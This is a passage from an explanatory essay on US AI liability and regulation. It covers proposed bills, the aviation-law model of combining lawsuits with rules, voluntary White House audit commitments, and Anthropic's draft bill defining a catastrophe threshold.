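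Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had earlier proposed a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act. It would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited liability. This might have changed the standard contracts in which developers cap what they owe business customers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would address another weakness, that many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. It would allow class actions, ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

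None of these proposals has become law. The Targeted News Service copy of Trahan's announcement describes the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft, meaning she was inviting comments before formally introducing it. Accounts differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. LaCasse reported on 2 October that the senators planned to introduce it, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they already had. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

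### Why aviation has both

A government does not have to choose between lawsuits and rules. Aviation, like many other industries, has both.

An aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration's approval for each design, and passengers' families can still sue if a defect causes a crash. On international flights, a treaty makes airlines strictly liable for injuries and deaths up to about $200,000 per passenger. They are liable for damages above that amount unless they prove they were not at fault. The treaty requires governments to make airlines carry insurance.

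Aviation law also partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from studying their own failures. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and federal law keeps its conclusions about their causes out of lawsuits for damages. OpenAI had no such protection when it invited METR's researchers in.

Bessent could reply that regulators know how to make aircraft safe but do not know what to require of AI developers. That is a fair objection to detailed design rules, but a much weaker one to rules that make companies report accidents or keep records, because officials can write those without predicting what will go wrong.

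Such rules can also make liability work better. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If victims can trace the harm and win only 30% of the time, the precaution saves the developer $3,000 in expected damages, so the developer does not take it. If a reporting rule raises that chance to 60%, the precaution saves $6,000 and becomes worthwhile. Economists call two policies complements when each makes the other more useful, and substitutes when having one reduces the need for the other.

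Whether people can still sue can depend on how lawmakers write the rules. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue a drug company even though the government had approved the drug's warning label. The same issue could arise with AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Most tort law is state law, so a broad override could remove the lawsuits Bessent wants to rely on.

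Catherine Sharkey's earlier work treats regulation and liability as complements. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she used medical products as a model because regulators and courts both oversee them and can learn from each other. She and Kenneth Abraham discussed their recent paper on tort law and AI risk in a podcast recorded in November 2026, titled *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. The title is about timing and is compatible with regulation coming later. Courts can hear a case only after somebody has been hurt, but they don't have to wait for the law, budget and staff that a new agency needs.

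The sponsors of the two October proposals don't treat liability as a substitute for regulation either. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal also have a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that Trahan published in June, would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

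### Voluntary audits and Anthropic's draft

The administration soon added some measures that apply before harm occurs. On 29 September, AI executives signed commitments at the White House that called for "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding".

An auditor needs a standard to check against, and whoever writes it must predict which controls will matter. The companies made these commitments voluntarily, but breaking them could still have legal consequences. California is already using OpenAI's safety policy against it, and a plaintiff could similarly use a failed audit to strengthen a negligence claim, even if the government never enforces the commitments.

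Anthropic has suggested a narrower role for the government. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the company gave lawmakers a draft bill that would allow action against advanced models only when they posed an imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026). Critics objected that the draft would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

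Some threshold makes sense if liability handles the smaller losses, because a rich developer can pay for those. At $10 million per life, the figure Weil uses, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, which the largest AI companies could probably pay but most deployers could not. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Officials would have to recognise a particular disaster shortly before it happened, which demands a more precise forecast than an ordinary safety rule does. This would be especially hard if the danger came from several companies' agents reacting to one another, since each model might look harmless on its own.
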